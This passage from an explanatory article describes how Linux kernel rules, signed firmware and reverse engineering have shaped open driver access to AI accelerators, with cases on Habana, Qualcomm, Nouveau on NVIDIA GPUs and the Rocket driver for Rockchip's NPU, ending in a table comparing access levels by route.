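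The argument resumed in 2021, when Habana wanted to let its accelerators exchange data directly with other devices. The code relied on a mechanism that the graphics developers maintained, and they objected. Habana then released the compiler for its programmable cores and a basic version of its runtime, and Linux's maintainers accepted the addition. Habana's driver maintainer, Oded Gabbay, later set up a dedicated section of Linux for accelerators, where the graphics developers' rule also applied. The section first appeared in Linux 6.2 in February 2023.

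Habana moved its driver there, and Intel and AMD added drivers for their laptop NPUs. Intel and AMD might have opened their software anyway, so Qualcomm's experience is the best evidence that the rule changes what vendors do. In 2020, Linux developers objected to Qualcomm's driver for the Cloud AI 100, a data-centre accelerator, because the software that used it was closed. Qualcomm later published a compiler and runtime, and the developers accepted the driver in 2023.

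The rule doesn't cover firmware, and a vendor can satisfy it with a basic compiler while selling a faster closed one. It also doesn't require a manual, so Intel's NPU can have an open compiler and still be at level 3. A vendor can avoid the rule by distributing its driver separately, as NVIDIA does. Apple has no reason to get a driver into Linux, so an outsider wrote the open driver for the Neural Engine.

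### What signed firmware did to Nouveau

Nouveau is an open driver for NVIDIA's GPUs. Volunteers began building it in the mid-2000s, largely by observing how NVIDIA's own driver controlled the hardware, and Linux has included it since 2010.

NVIDIA began requiring signed firmware for some of the processors inside its GPUs in 2014, with the second generation of Maxwell chips. It eventually gave Nouveau the firmware for drawing graphics but not the firmware for controlling the clock speed, so the GPUs stayed at their low startup speed. Even with a perfect compiler and driver from Nouveau's developers, the cards would still run far more slowly than with NVIDIA's software.

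NVIDIA removed this obstacle for Turing and later chips, whose GPU System Processor manages the clock. Linux distributions can include the processor's signed firmware, and Nouveau has been able to use it to raise the clock speed since Linux 6.7, released in January 2024. Owners of affected pre-Turing chips still can't do this. Both outcomes depended on which firmware NVIDIA chose to release, and the developers' skill made little difference.

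### What a small team did on Rockchip's NPU

The work is much easier on a chip without a firmware lock, such as Rockchip's RK3588, which is popular in single-board computers. Its NPU has three cores and an advertised speed of 6 TOPS. Rockchip's compiler and runtime for the NPU are closed.

Tomeu Vizoso began writing open replacements in early 2024. Vizoso could build on earlier reverse engineering and on a chapter about the NPU in Rockchip's reference manual. The NPU's design also resembles NVDLA, an accelerator that NVIDIA published as open source in 2017. Within weeks, Vizoso's software was detecting objects in video at about 30 frames a second, using one of the NPU's three cores.

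Linux 6.18, released in November 2025, includes the resulting driver, called Rocket. It does little more than switch the NPU on and off, assign memory and submit jobs. The open-source Mesa project handles the rest, and anyone can change the code it uses to translate a model into commands for the chip.

Rockchip's software still does more than Rocket. It can divide one model among all three cores, giving it up to three times the computing power Vizoso used in the 2024 demonstration. It also runs many more kinds of model, including language models, whereas Rocket began with small int8 image networks. The demonstration's frame rate doesn't show how the two compare on a single core, but it is high enough for a live camera.

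### The access each route has delivered

The table gives the highest access level each route has delivered in practice, with or without vendor support. The reverse-engineered routes to the Neural Engine work on Macs, so the DMA is the only one of these routes that could lead to more access for iPhone apps that people can install normally.

| Route | Access level delivered so far | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
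| DMA request to Apple | None beyond level 2 in the public record | Apple decides first whether a request is eligible |
| DMA decision on Google | None yet; equal treatment for outside models due by August 2027 | Exception for internal parts of Android |
| Reverse engineering on macOS (ANEForge) | 3, and part of 4 | Apple's compiler and signature check; not allowed in iPhone apps |
| Open Neural Engine driver for Asahi Linux | 3 | Models still have to go through Apple's compiler |
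| Linux rule for accelerators | 3 on Intel's NPU; 5, apart from firmware, on AMD's | Doesn't require manuals or open firmware |
| Nouveau on NVIDIA's GPUs | 5, apart from firmware | Low clock speed on chips from 2014 until Turing |
| Rocket on Rockchip's NPU | 5, with fixed functions | Supports fewer models than Rockchip's software |
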